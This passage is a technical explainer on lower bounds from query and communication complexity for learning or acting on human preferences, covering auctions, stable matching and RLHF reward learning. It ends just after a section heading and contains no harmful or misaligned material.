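# How Many Questions It Takes to Learn Human Preferences: Lower Bounds from Query and Communication Complexity

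## What does it mean to prove that a number of questions is necessary?

Query complexity and communication complexity are branches of theoretical computer science that measure how much information someone must gather to solve a problem. The first counts questions and the second counts bits, where one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can convey. Computer scientist Andrew Yao began the study of communication complexity in 1979 with computers in mind, and economists and computer scientists have since applied both measures to human preferences. An auctioneer, mediator or committee choosing for other people doesn't know at first what they want, and each answer takes someone's time.

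The main results in both fields are lower bounds, which are proofs that no method, known or unknown, can solve a problem with fewer than a stated number of questions or bits. Proving that a number of questions is necessary is harder than proving that a number is enough. One can show that 25 questions are enough by describing a procedure that uses 25, but showing that 21 are too few requires ruling out every possible procedure that uses 21. As Erickson (2013) points out in the lecture notes *Lower Bounds*, examining a single algorithm is not enough for this.

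The subject has a new use in value learning, which means inferring what people want from their judgments or behaviour so that an AI system can act on it. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers fit a reward function (a numerical score) to the comparisons and then train the model to score well. Human judgments are the scarce input, because each one takes a person's attention, while a model can produce millions of candidate answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers collect comparisons partly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Even so, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes good preference data as expensive and slow to collect at scale. *Deep Learning for Physicists*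 (2026) presents the fitted reward function as a substitute for people that lets developers ask them less often.

### Valuations and queries

A valuation is a function giving the value a person places on each option or bundle of items. Throughout, n is the number of people and m is the number of items or options. If a person will get exactly one of m options, her valuation is a list of m numbers. If she may get several items at once, the list can be far longer, because the value of a bundle need not be the sum of the values of its items. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) give the example of a left shoe and a right shoe, which are valuable together but almost worthless separately, in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*. A valuation may need a separate number for each of the 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles, which is 1,023 numbers for ten items.

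A query is one question to one person, of a kind fixed in advance. Three kinds recur in the literature:

- A value query: "How much is this bundle worth to you?"
- A comparison query: "Which of these two do you prefer?"
- A demand query: "At these prices, which bundle would you buy?"

Suppose the pair of shoes is worth $100 to someone and each single shoe $5. If each shoe costs $40, she answers a demand query by taking both, and if each costs $60, she takes neither. Answering even one demand query honestly may require her to weigh every possible bundle against its price, and the query count doesn't include that work. Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues (2014), in *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication*, stress that people often also have to do work to form their preferences, for instance by conducting interviews, before they can report them. Other problems call for other kinds of queries,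 and researchers who study how to divide a cake use queries about slices and cuts.

### Questions and bits

The query complexity of a problem is the fewest queries of an allowed kind that solve it on its hardest input, where the input is people's preferences. Communication complexity is the fewest bits people must exchange to solve the problem on its hardest input, with messages of any form allowed. A protocol is a set of rules that determines who speaks next and what that person sends. The only real constraint, according to Roughgarden (2015) in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, is that what a person sends can depend only on her own input and the messages so far. The model doesn't count the time people spend thinking. It also assumes that everyone cooperates and tells the truth, so lying plays no part in either measure.

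A comparison query has two possible answers, so answering it takes one bit. The question doesn't have to be sent, because anyone who knows the rules and has heard the earlier answers can work out which question comes next. Any method that uses c comparison queries is therefore a protocol that uses c bits, so a problem that requires B bits of communication requires at least B comparison queries. Gonczarowski and colleagues use this argument to turn a lower bound on bits into a lower bound on yes-or-no questions of every possible type. Longer answers weaken the bound by at most a factor of their length in bits. The answer to a demand query is one of 2^m bundles, which takes m bits to send, so a problem that requires B bits requires at least B/m demand queries.

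A comparison carries at most one bit of information, and real comparisons may carry less. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models an evaluator with limited time and attention and shows that her one-bit label can contain far less than one bit of information about what she values. The proofs in this section assume exact answers, but developers who fit reward functions usually assume partly random ones. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which people pick the better option more reliably when the gap in value between the options is larger.

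Exact counts are often messy, so researchers mostly describe how the number of questions grows with m. The number is O(m²) if, for all large m, it is at most some constant times m². It is Ω(m²) if, for all large m, it is at least some positive constant times m², and Θ(m²) if both hold. Upper bounds are therefore usually written with O and lower bounds with Ω. The notation hides constants, so a method that asks 3m questions and one that asks 300m are both Θ(m), even though the second asks 100 times as many. The notation is most useful when two growth rates differ so much that constants hardly matter, as with m² and 2^m.

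### Counting the outcomes

The simplest way to prove a lower bound is to count. Suppose a questioner wants to learn a person's strict ranking of three options. There are six possible rankings, but two yes-or-no questions can be answered in only four ways, so at least two rankings must produce the same answers. The questioner cannot tell those rankings apart, so any guess will be wrong for at least one of them. Learning the ranking therefore takes at least three questions, and three are enough because there are only three pairs to compare.

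In general, k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k cases. Erickson presents the argument as a decision tree, with a question at each fork and an outcome at the end of each branch. If a problem has N possible outcomes, the tree needs at least N branch ends. Since each fork splits two ways, some path through the tree must contain at least log₂ N questions.

Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings. The answers to 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 of them, while 22 can distinguish up to 4,194,304 cases, so ranking ten options needs at least 22 comparisons. Equivalently, log₂(10!) is about 21.8, which rounds up to 22.

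A careful method known since 1959 ranks ten options in at most 22 comparisons, so the counting bound is exact in this case. A more natural method adds one option at a time to the ranking, comparing it with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. That takes 25 comparisons in the worst case. The counting bound is not always exact, since for twelve options it is 29 and the true minimum is 30.

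For larger m, Erickson uses the inequality m! > (m/e)^m, where e is about 2.718. Taking logarithms shows that ranking requires more than m log₂ m − 1.44m comparisons, which is Ω(m log m). Standard sorting methods such as mergesort use O(m log m) comparisons, so ranking takes Θ(m log m).

This proof relies only on each question having two possible answers, so the bound of 22 holds for yes-or-no questions of any kind. For ranking, then, plain comparisons are about as good as any other yes-or-no questions.

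### The adversary

Now suppose the questioner wants only the person's favourite among the ten options. Counting shows only that at least four comparisons are needed, because three answers can separate at most eight cases and there are ten possible favourites. The true number is nine, and proving it takes a different idea.

Computer scientists use the term "adversary" for an imaginary respondent who has no preferences in advance and makes up her answers as she goes, keeping them consistent and giving away as little as she can. In Erickson's version of the argument, she numbers the options 1 to 10 and always claims to prefer the higher number. Each comparison produces one loser, so after eight comparisons at least two options have never lost. One of these is option 10. Suppose another is option 4. If the questioner stops now and announces that 10 is the favourite, the respondent can say that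 4 was her favourite all along and that she ranks the other nine as before. This contradicts none of her answers, because option 4 has never lost a comparison. If the questioner announces any other option, he is wrong because she can keep her original order, in which 10 is the favourite.

So eight comparisons are not enough, whichever eight the questioner chooses and in whatever order he makes them. Nine are enough, because he can compare two options and then compare the winner so far with each of the remaining eight in turn. The result also applies to honest respondents. No questioner can distinguish the devious respondent from an honest person whose preferences fit the same answers, so a method that fails against her also fails for some honest person.

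Finding the favourite also shows why a lower bound on comparison queries need not be a lower bound on communication. A questioner who can ask any yes-or-no question can number the options in binary and ask for the favourite's number one digit at a time, beginning with "Is it odd?" Four questions are then enough. The gap between this count and the number of comparisons needed grows quickly with the number of options.

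| Options | Ranking by comparisons (at least) | Favourite by comparisons | Favourite by any yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 525 | 99 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 999 | 10 |

Erickson concludes that the choice of allowed questions is crucial, since a powerful enough question makes any problem trivial. For example, "Which option is your favourite?" would identify the favourite in one question. Whether it is realistic to allow only comparisons depends on the respondent. Someone who can see all ten options and knows her preferences can easily say whether her favourite has an odd number, but an evaluator who has read only two of a model's thousand possible answers cannot, so the larger figures for comparisons are the relevant ones for her.

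### Fooling sets

Both arguments so far concern one respondent. When the relevant facts are spread over several people, a problem with only two possible outcomes may still require a long conversation, but counting outcomes shows only that somebody must send at least one bit.

Take two friends, Ann and Ben, and two films. Each of them likes both films, one of them or neither, and they want to know whether there is a film they both like. Consider four situations in which the answer is no:

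- Ann likes neither film, and Ben likes both.
- Ann likes only the first, and Ben only the second.
- Ann likes only the second, and Ben only the first.
- Ann likes both, and Ben neither.

Suppose a protocol produced the same conversation in two of these situations, such as the second, where Ann likes only the first film, and the third, where she likes only the second film. Now suppose Ann and Ben both like only the first film. Each person's messages depend only on their own tastes and what they have heard, so at every step Ann sends what she would have sent in the second situation, and Ben sends what he would have sent in the third. Those two conversations were identical, so the new one matches them and ends with the same verdict, that no film suits both. That verdict is false, because they both like the first film. We can get the same contradiction from any two situations on the list by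 combining one person's tastes from one with the other person's tastes from the other, so all four situations must produce different conversations.

A set of inputs like these four is called a fooling set. All its members have the same correct answer, but swapping Ann's opinions between any two of them produces at least one input with the opposite answer. *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) adds the small refinement that a protocol needs at least one more conversation for inputs with the opposite answer. Ann and Ben therefore need at least five different conversations. Two bits allow only four, so they need three bits. Three are enough, because Ann can send her two opinions and Ben can reply with the verdict.

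With m films, the fooling set consists of every case in which Ben likes exactly the films Ann does not. There are 2^m such cases, so the friends need m + 1 bits. In the worst case, they can do no better than to have Ann tell Ben her opinion of every film. Computer scientists call this problem disjointness, and it is part of many other problems. Gonczarowski and three colleagues use it to study the matching of n women with n men, each of whom ranks everyone on the other side. A matching is stable if no woman and man prefer each other to their partners. The researchers encode a disjointness problem with on the order of n² entries in the rankings, so that anyone who finds a stable matching has also solved the disjointness problem. Finding a stable matching must therefore take Ω(n²) bits. This kind of argument, called a reduction, lets researchers prove one hard bound and reuse it for many problems.

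### How the rules change the count

Ranking ten options takes 22 comparisons only if the questioning is adaptive, meaning each question may depend on earlier answers. If the questioner must write out all his questions beforehand, he has to ask about all 45 pairs. If he leaves out any pair, the person may rank those two options next to each other, and then no other comparison reveals which comes first. A fixed list for finding the favourite also needs all 45, since an omitted pair might be the person's top two. Adaptive questioning cuts the number of questions by about half for a ranking and by four fifths for a favourite. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, give the economic reason why adaptive questioning helps, which is that nobody needs to report her value for an outcome that earlier messages have ruled out. RLHF comes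 in both forms. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes offline RLHF, which works from a fixed collection of comparisons, from online RLHF, in which developers gather more during training.

The protocols so far are deterministic, which means that a person's preferences and the earlier messages determine what she sends. A randomised protocol also uses coin flips and may err with some small probability, but it sometimes needs far fewer bits. Suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether they like exactly the same films. The cases in which their lists agree form a fooling set, so a deterministic protocol needs m + 1 bits for m films. With a randomised protocol, they can select films at random by publicly flipping a coin for each one, and Ann can announce whether she likes an odd or even number of the selected films. Ben's answer always matches hers if their lists are the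 same, but only half the time if the lists differ. After twenty rounds, the chance of missing a difference is below one in a million, and they have used 21 bits, including one for Ben to report the result, however many films there are.

Randomness gives no such saving for disjointness, which still requires Ω(m) bits, so the bound for stable matching also holds for randomised protocols. Researchers often prove such bounds using a lemma of Yao's. A randomised protocol amounts to choosing a deterministic protocol at random. If there is a distribution over inputs on which every deterministic protocol that uses few bits errs often, then every randomised protocol that uses few bits also errs often on at least one input.

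Checking an answer can take much less communication than finding it. Computer scientists model checking with a nondeterministic protocol, where "nondeterministic" does not mean random. Nisan and Segal describe it by imagining an all-knowing oracle who announces an outcome together with evidence for it. Each person then accepts or rejects the announcement by looking only at her own preferences. Someone who already knows a person's ranking of ten options can prove it correct with nine comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, although discovering it takes 22. But checking a person's favourite takes the same nine comparisons as finding it, because each of the other options must lose at least once.

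The full record of any ordinary protocol can serve as the oracle's evidence, so solving a problem takes at least as much communication as verifying its answer. Any lower bound on verification is therefore also a lower bound on solving, and verification is usually easier to analyse. Fooling sets give these stronger bounds. The oracle can prove to Ann and Ben that they share a taste by naming one film, which takes about log₂ m bits, but he needs m bits to prove that they share none.

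All of these figures are for the hardest input, and typical inputs may need fewer questions. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's standard procedure for stable matching takes Θ(n²) steps in the worst case but only Θ(n log n) on average if everyone's ranking is random. Real preferences are neither random nor chosen to be hard to learn, so an average is informative only to the extent that its assumed distribution resembles them. Averaging also doesn't always help. If all 3,628,800 rankings of ten options are equally likely, any method based on comparisons still needs at least 21.8 comparisons on average.

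## Can one act well on preferences without learning them in full?

Ranking ten options takes 22 comparisons and finding the favourite takes nine, so the number of questions depends on what the questioner needs to know. Blum and colleagues study this difference in auctions. They use "learning" to mean recovering a person's whole valuation, enough to predict her answer about any bundle, and "elicitation" to mean asking just enough to make a good decision. An auctioneer with two bidders, for instance, has to find the split of the items with the highest total value. Developers who try to identify a whole reward function face a learning problem in this sense.

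Their simplest example is a collector, here called Ann, who will pay $100 for a full set of m items but at most $50 if even one is missing. The other bidder, Ben, would pay at most $50 for everything. If the auctioneer divides the set, each share is worth at most $50 to the person who gets it, so no division beats the $100 from giving Ann the full set. Establishing this takes m + 2 value queries: one to each bidder about the full set, and one to Ann about each bundle that lacks a single item. The auctioneer doesn't need to ask about smaller bundles because of a standard assumption called free disposal, which says that extra items never make a bundle worth less, since the owner can throw them away. For ten items, the auctioneer can choose the best allocation with 12 answers, even though the two valuations contain 2,046 numbers in total, and still have little idea what either bidder would pay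 for most bundles.

Anyone who has learned both valuations can work out the best split without asking anything more, so elicitation never needs more questions than exact learning. But it may need far fewer, so a lower bound on learning may greatly overstate the number of questions needed to find the best split.

### The odd bundle of shoes

To show how large the gap can be, Blum and colleagues use a construction by the computer scientist Dana Angluin. The m items are m/2 pairs of shoes. Any bundle with at least one matching pair is worth exactly $1 to Ann. One other bundle, which contains a single shoe from each pair, is also worth $1 to her. A coin flip for each pair determines whether this bundle has the left shoe or the right.

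Suppose a questioner knows all of this except the coin flips and wants to learn Ann's preferences in full using value queries. Asking about a bundle that contains a matching pair is useless, because the answer is always $1. Any other bundle has at most one shoe from each pair, so the answer is $0 unless it is exactly the odd bundle. Each wrong guess therefore eliminates at most one of the 2^(m/2) candidates. On average the questioner must try about half of them, which takes about 2^(m/2−1) value queries, or 524,288 for 40 shoes.

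Now an auctioneer has to split the 40 shoes between Ann and Ben, who has the same taste for pairs and an odd bundle of his own. If the auctioneer knows that both like matching pairs, he doesn't need to ask any questions. He can give Ann one pair and Ben the rest. Each share is worth $1 to its owner, the most any bundle could be worth to either of them. The auctioneer can ignore Ann's odd bundle because it is worth no more to her than a pair, but a learner has to find it because it changes her answer to one possible question.

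The auctioneer may not know which pairs each bidder likes, and the two bidders may like different ones. Blum and colleagues prove that polynomially many value queries (at most some fixed power of m) are still enough if each bidder wants at most one bundle of more than two items. The auctioneer first asks Ann about every item and every pair, which takes 820 questions for 40 items. If she likes two bundles with no item in common, the auctioneer asks Ben about all the items outside the first bundle, then about all the items outside the second. If Ben likes either set, both bidders can be happy. If he likes neither, every bundle he wants includes an item from each of Ann's two bundles, so he can want at most four pairs.

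With so few pairs to avoid, the auctioneer can easily find Ben's large bundle. She finds a bundle he likes that contains none of those pairs, then removes items one at a time for as long as he still likes what is left. If instead every two of Ann's small bundles overlap, there are either at most three of them or they all share an item, and the same method finds her large bundle. The total for 40 items stays below 1,000 questions. When a bidder likes many separate pairs, the large bundle is hard for a learner to find, but the auctioneer has many other ways to satisfy that bidder.

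### Decisions that need few answers

When the procedure ends, the auctioneer knows one bidder's list of desired bundles. Suppose that bidder is Ann, her list has t bundles, and Ben's valuation is entirely unknown. Some best split gives Ann either exactly one bundle from her list or nothing, because any further item is worthless to her and might be worth something to Ben. The auctioneer can therefore find a best split with t + 1 value queries to Ben, one for the full set and one for what remains after removing each of Ann's t bundles, however complicated Ben's valuation is.

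Another short proof, which Blum and colleagues credit to Noam Nisan, applies when Ann's values are additive, meaning that she values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. The auctioneer asks her for the value of each item, announces those values as prices, and asks Ben what he would buy. Ben chooses the bundle that maximises his value minus Ann's value for the same items. That difference equals the total value of the split minus Ann's value for the full set, which is fixed, so giving Ben his chosen bundle and Ann the rest is the best split. Suppose Ben is the earlier shopper who values a pair of shoes at $100, and so buys both at $40 each but neither at $60 each. If Ann values each shoe at $40, he gets the pair, and the total is $100 instead of $80. If she values each at $60, she keeps both, which are worth $120 to her. The method uses m value queries and one demand query, and it reveals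 only which bundle Ben would choose at Ann's prices.

When bidders want only small bundles, a best split is easy to find even if both lists are unknown. Suppose no desired bundle has more than log₂ m of the m items. The auctioneer assigns each item to Ann or Ben by a coin flip, asks both to value their shares, and repeats. With probability at least 1/m², a random split gives both bidders the bundles they would get in a best split, so polynomially many attempts almost certainly succeed. For 64 items and bundles of at most six, about 19,000 random splits find a best one with 99% probability. But there are 74,974,368 bundles of exactly six items, and Ann might want any combination of them, so learning which ones she wants takes at least that many yes-or-no answers.

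Learning can be harder than deciding even when valuations are short enough to write down. Blum and colleagues show this with a bidder who likes every bundle of at least s items except one bundle of exactly s. Naming the exception describes her valuation completely. But with 32 items, learning her valuation through value queries takes at least 565,722,720 questions in the worst case, because the only way to find the exception is to ask about it.

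Splitting the items between two such bidders takes nine questions. The auctioneer finds Ann's s with six questions by repeated halving, then needs at most two more to find two different bundles of that size that she likes. The ninth question asks Ben whether he likes what remains after removing the first of these bundles. If he does, that split satisfies both. If he doesn't, the auctioneer gives Ann the second bundle and Ben the rest. Ben likes this new remainder if the earlier one was his one exception. Otherwise, he needs more items than Ann can spare, and no split satisfies both.

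### When the decision depends on the hidden bundle

Elicitation is harder for some lists of desired bundles. A share is worth as much as the best listed bundle it contains. In logic, such a list is called a monotone DNF formula. Blum and colleagues prove that elicitation for these valuations can take 2^Ω(√m) value queries.

Suppose 900 items are arranged in a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns, and that Ann is happy with any complete row and Ben with any complete column. Every row shares an item with every column, so no split can give Ann a row and Ben a column. Now suppose a coin is flipped for each item, and that Ann is also happy with the bundle of all the heads and Ben with the bundle of all the tails. These two bundles don't overlap, so giving Ann the heads and Ben the tails makes both happy.

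Suppose the auctioneer knows everything except the coin flips. Asking Ann about a bundle with a complete row is useless, so the auctioneer should ask her only about bundles missing at least one item from each row. She likes such a bundle only if all the missing items landed tails. At least 30 items are missing, so the chance that she likes it is at most 1 in 2^30. The same bound holds for Ben, with columns in place of rows. The auctioneer therefore needs about 537 million value queries on average, even though each bidder wants only 31 bundles. Someone who already knew the coin flips could prove the answer with two questions, by asking each bidder about their proposed share.

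Demand queries help only a little. At any prices, there is at least a one-half chance that the heads in a given row cost at least half as much as the whole row. If this happens in at least two rows, Ann's hidden bundle costs at least as much as the cheapest of those rows, so she has no reason to name it. The chance that it happens in at most one of 30 rows is no more than 31 in 2^30, so the average number of questions is still at least 17 million.

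Even a nearly perfect model of both bidders would not help. A model that included every row and column but left out the two hidden bundles would still predict the answer correctly for almost every randomly chosen bundle, but an auctioneer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that no split satisfies both bidders. Blum and colleagues note that elicitation can therefore be much harder than approximate learning, although it is never harder than exact learning.

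These demand queries put a price on each item. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, allow a separate price for each bundle, which makes the grid manageable. The auctioneer keeps a provisional model of each bidder, computes the best split according to the models, and sets bundle prices at which each share should be its owner's best purchase. If every bidder agrees, the split is optimal, and the auctioneer can stop even if the models are wrong elsewhere. If a bidder names a better purchase, that bidder's model must have the wrong value for one of the two bundles, and value queries show which. The method needs at most about 56,000 questions for the 900-item grid. The number of questions grows with the length of the bidders' lists, though, and Nisan and Segal proved that for unrestricted valuations no type of query avoids exponential communication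 in the worst case.

The grid is designed to be difficult. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, simulated auctions in which an automated auctioneer kept asking bidders questions until it had proved that its split of the items was the best. As the number of items grew, the number of questions it asked became a vanishing fraction of the number needed to learn the bidders' full valuations. The bidders' values were randomly generated because real ones were not publicly available, so the experiments are only weak evidence about actual auctions.

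### Favourites, acceptable sets and shortlists

A planner who surveys one person may also need only part of her preferences. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (Kumar, 2026) studies surveys that record a person's choice from each menu in a fixed collection. Suppose there are ten products and she may also take nothing. A single menu with all eleven options reveals her favourite. To find which products she considers acceptable, meaning better than nothing, the planner can offer each product against nothing, which takes ten menus. Ten is also the counting bound for yes-or-no questions, since there are 2^10 possible acceptable sets. To learn her complete ranking of the products, the planner would need to offer all 45 pairs.

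Kumar asks when menus can reveal the information the planner wants and nothing else. They can for the favourite and for the acceptable set, but not for a shortlist of the best k acceptable products if k is more than one and less than the total. Suppose there are three acceptable products, A, B and C, and the shortlist has two places. Someone who ranks them A, B, C has a different shortlist from someone who ranks them A, C, B. Only a menu with B and C but without A separates these two people, since both would choose A if they could. But that menu also separates someone who ranks them B, C, A from someone who ranks them C, B, A, even though their shortlists are the same. The planner can therefore learn the shortlist only by also learning other information about preferences.

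A planner choosing for a group may need only an option that everyone accepts. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies a planner who proposes lotteries over m options, such as sending 90% of traffic to one AI model and 10% to a safer fallback. Each of n people accepts a lottery if its average value to her reaches her minimum. Learning one person's acceptance rule exactly takes O(m log(1/ε)) accept-or-reject questions, where ε is the precision of her values. The paper's randomised method learns the rules of about m³ log n people on average, ignoring constants. For three options and a million people, that is a few hundred. The method must still question nearly everyone at least once, because anyone it skips might reject the result.

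In elections, the saving depends on the voting rule. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026), a questioner can ask voters for their next favourite and stop once the winner is certain. If the option with the most first choices wins, asking every voter for her favourite takes at most about twice as many questions as were needed in hindsight. If the rule must elect any option that beats every other by majority, this ratio can grow in proportion to m.

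### When a learning bound carries over

In all these problems, the questioner can stop when a single decision is best for every set of preferences that fits the answers. *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of this condition for linear optimisation, where the value of a choice is the sum of contributions from its parts and the questioner fixes all questions in advance. The data are sufficient if and only if any two possible sets of values that would produce the same data have the same best choices. A later and fuller paper, *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), applies the test to a city choosing a subway route. The city needs to learn from its surveys how costs differ between the routes that could turn out cheapest. If all of those routes share a tunnel,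 its cost cannot affect the choice, so the city doesn't have to survey it.

This test explains the difference between the shoes and the grid. The auctioneer can give Ann the same pair whatever her odd bundle is. In the grid, each pattern of coin flips requires a different split, so the auctioneer has to discover the pattern. If the auctioneer could ask "Did this item land heads?", 900 questions would be enough. The problem is exponentially hard only if the auctioneer is limited to queries that almost always get an uninformative answer. A lower bound on learning preferences also applies to making a decision when the facts that are hard to learn can change the best choice and the questions allowed for the decision don't reveal those facts any faster.

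Whether those facts matter can depend on the other bidder. Blum and colleagues show this by turning a method for finding splits into a method for learning. A learner starts with a guess about which bundles Ann likes and invents a second bidder, who is satisfied with a share exactly when Ann would dislike the remaining items under that guess. Any split that satisfies both bidders gives Ann a bundle she likes that was missing from the guess. If no such split exists, the guess already includes every bundle she likes. In the shoe example, a learner who knows only about the pairs would invent a bidder who wants at least one shoe from every pair. The only split that satisfies both gives Ann her odd bundle, so the auctioneer has to find it after all. For many classes of desired-bundle lists, a method that needs few questions to find splits against all such invented bidders would therefore also let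 a learner find the whole list with few questions.

Finding the very best decision can also take many queries even when the missing knowledge barely affects the outcome. In another of their examples, 20 items have known values of $1, $2, $4 and so on, doubling each time, and each bidder values one secret bundle at 50 cents more than the sum of its items. The best split must give at least one bidder their secret bundle, and finding such a bundle can take 1,048,575 value queries. Ignoring the secret bundles loses at most $1 out of a total of about $1,048,575.

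Some preferences can be learned in full with so few queries that the distinction between learning them and acting well on them matters less. *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, 2003) considers a software agent that books holidays for a customer. A flight and a hotel are worthless to her separately, which is an all-or-nothing requirement, and she will visit only one destination, so her value for several trips is the maximum among them. If her valuation can be written as a formula that combines sums, maximums and all-or-nothing requirements and mentions each item only once, O(m²) value queries are enough to learn all of it.

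Without assumptions like these, choosing can be intractable too. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study outcomes scored on several objectives, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. If we know only that people never prefer a lower score on any objective, finding the outcome with the highest total value for just two people can take a number of bits exponential in the number of objectives. They therefore assume that each person's valuation is a weighted sum of the scores. With that assumption, their study of heart transplant policy needed only about 40 comparisons per participant.

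They tested the assumption by giving language models the participants' answers and written explanations, and none of the models predicted choices more accurately than the weighted sums. Measured by the combined weights, current US policy achieves 66% of the value of the best possible allocation in hindsight, and the optimised policy achieves 95%. Both percentages depend on the elicited weights being correct, and they exclude any value that the weighted sums leave out.

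## When does even a roughly good decision need exponentially many bits?

The 900-item grid was hard because the auctioneer could ask only certain kinds of questions. Nisan and Segal allowed any question and studied how many bits people must exchange to divide m items well if everyone answers honestly and may value bundles in any way. Auction designers had proposed many formats that ask each bidder about only a few bundles, hoping to find a good division without learning everyone's full preferences. Nisan and Segal proved that no format can guarantee this when valuations are unrestricted. With two bidders, an auctioneer can secure half of the best possible total value by asking two questions, but guaranteeing any larger fraction takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with m.

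### Why a best split comes with prices

Suppose one painting is for sale. Ann says it is worth at least $50 to her, and Ben says it is worth at most $50 to him. The auctioneer now knows that giving it to Ann is best. He also knows a price, $50, at which Ann is willing to buy and Ben has no reason to. Nisan and Segal show that anyone who has heard enough to be sure that a split of the items is best can always work out prices that support it in this way.

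These prices can be complicated, since each person may face a separate price for every bundle. They support a split if each person likes her share at least as much as any other bundle after subtracting the prices, and no other split would bring the seller more revenue. Such prices prove that the split is best, because the total value is the sum of everyone's net benefits and the seller's revenue, and no other split can raise any of these.

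The new part is the converse. Suppose a conversation ends with Ann getting bundle A. We set her price for A at zero, and her price for any other bundle at the largest amount by which it could be worth more to her than A, given everything she has said. She then has no reason to switch. We set Ben's prices the same way. The prices in any other split add up to Ann's largest possible gain plus Ben's. Any valuation that fits Ann's messages can occur together with any that fits Ben's, and the chosen split has to be best for all these combinations. The two largest gains therefore cannot add up to more than zero, so no other split brings in more revenue.

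The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices summarise knowledge scattered among many people. Nisan and Segal's proof supports this view without relying on self-interest. It shows that even perfectly sincere people must reveal supporting prices to find a best split.

*The Communication Requirements of Social Choice Rules and Supporting Budget Sets* (Segal, 2005) extends the argument to decisions that don't involve money. Each person gets a menu of outcomes, and the chosen outcome must be their favourite on that menu. For a stable matching, whenever a woman and a man are not partners, one of them must be on the other's menu, which shows that at least one of them prefers their current partner. With n women and n men, there are n² − n such pairs, which is consistent with the Ω(n²) bound for stable matching.

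### Two people with unrestricted valuations

The cost of finding a best split now depends on how many different price lists people might need. To show that they might need all of them, Nisan and Segal define a dual for every valuation v. If M is the set of all items, the dual is

ṽ(S) = v(M) − v(M without S).

For the shopper who values a pair of shoes at $100 and a single shoe at $5, the dual valuation puts $95 on each single shoe and $100 on the pair. If Ann has the original valuation and Ben has the dual, the total is $100 when either of them gets both shoes, and $5 + $95 = $100 when they get one each. With any valuation v, if Ann gets S and Ben gets the rest, the total is v(S) + [v(M) − v(S)] = v(M), whatever S is.

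Pairing every valuation Ann might have with its dual for Ben gives a fooling set. If two of these pairs, (v, ṽ) and (w, w̃), led to the same conversation and so gave Ann the same bundle T, the mixed pairs (v, w̃) and (w, ṽ) would lead to that conversation too, as with the two friends choosing a film. Giving T to Ann would then have to be best for both mixed pairs.

- For (v, w̃), giving Ann S produces a total of v(S) − w(S) + w(M), so T must make v(S) − w(S) as large as possible.
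- For (w, ṽ), giving Ann S produces a total of w(S) − v(S) + v(M), so T must make v(S) − w(S) as small as possible.

If the largest and smallest values of v(S) − w(S) occur at the same bundle, the difference is the same for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, so v and w are identical.

Each of Ann's possible valuations therefore needs its own conversation. This means that finding a best split takes at least as much communication as describing her whole valuation, which takes one number for each of the 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles. That much is also enough, because Ann can send Ben her whole valuation and let him pick the split. Counting numbers could understate the communication, since many numbers can be packed into one very long number by interleaving their digits. Nisan and Segal rule this out by requiring that a small error in a message make only a small difference to its meaning.

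The proof so far concerns exact optimality, which may seem too strict a requirement when a worse split loses only a cent, as in the shoe example. But if every bundle is worth either 0 or 1 to each person, a method that always secures more than half of the best total must find a best split every time. The total can only be 0, 1 or 2, so any worse split achieves at most half of the best total.

To count such valuations, suppose a bundle with fewer than half the items is worth 0, a bundle with more than half is worth 1, and each bundle with exactly half is worth either 0 or 1. There are C(m, m/2) bundles with exactly half the items, the number of ways to choose m/2 items from m. That makes 2^C(m, m/2) valuations, and the dual of each has the same form. Guaranteeing more than half of the best total therefore takes at least C(m, m/2) bits.

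With four items, A, B, C and D, there are six pairs, so the bound is six bits. Suppose Ann is happy with any pair that includes A, and no others. Under the dual valuation, Ben is happy with his pair exactly when Ann is unhappy with hers, so he also needs A, and they cannot both be happy. If Ben would also accept the pair C and D, Ann could take A and B and both would be happy. Finding out whether such a split exists is the film problem with the six even splits in place of films.

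| Items | Numbers needed for a best split | Bits needed to guarantee more than half | Typing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 6 | under a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 252 | 9 seconds |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 155,117,520 | 67 days |
| 40 | 1,099,511,627,775 | 137,846,528,820 | 164 years |

The typing times use Nisan and Segal's assumption of 200 keystrokes a minute, without breaks, at eight bits per keystroke. Guaranteeing only half of the maximum total value is easy by comparison. The auctioneer asks each of the two people what the full set is worth to them and gives everything to whoever names the higher value. No split can be worth more than the sum of the two values, and the higher value is at least half of that sum.

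As with the films, most of the communication is needed to rule out splits. For 30 items, an oracle can prove in 30 bits that some split makes both people happy, but needs 155 million bits to prove that no split does.

### More people and average cases

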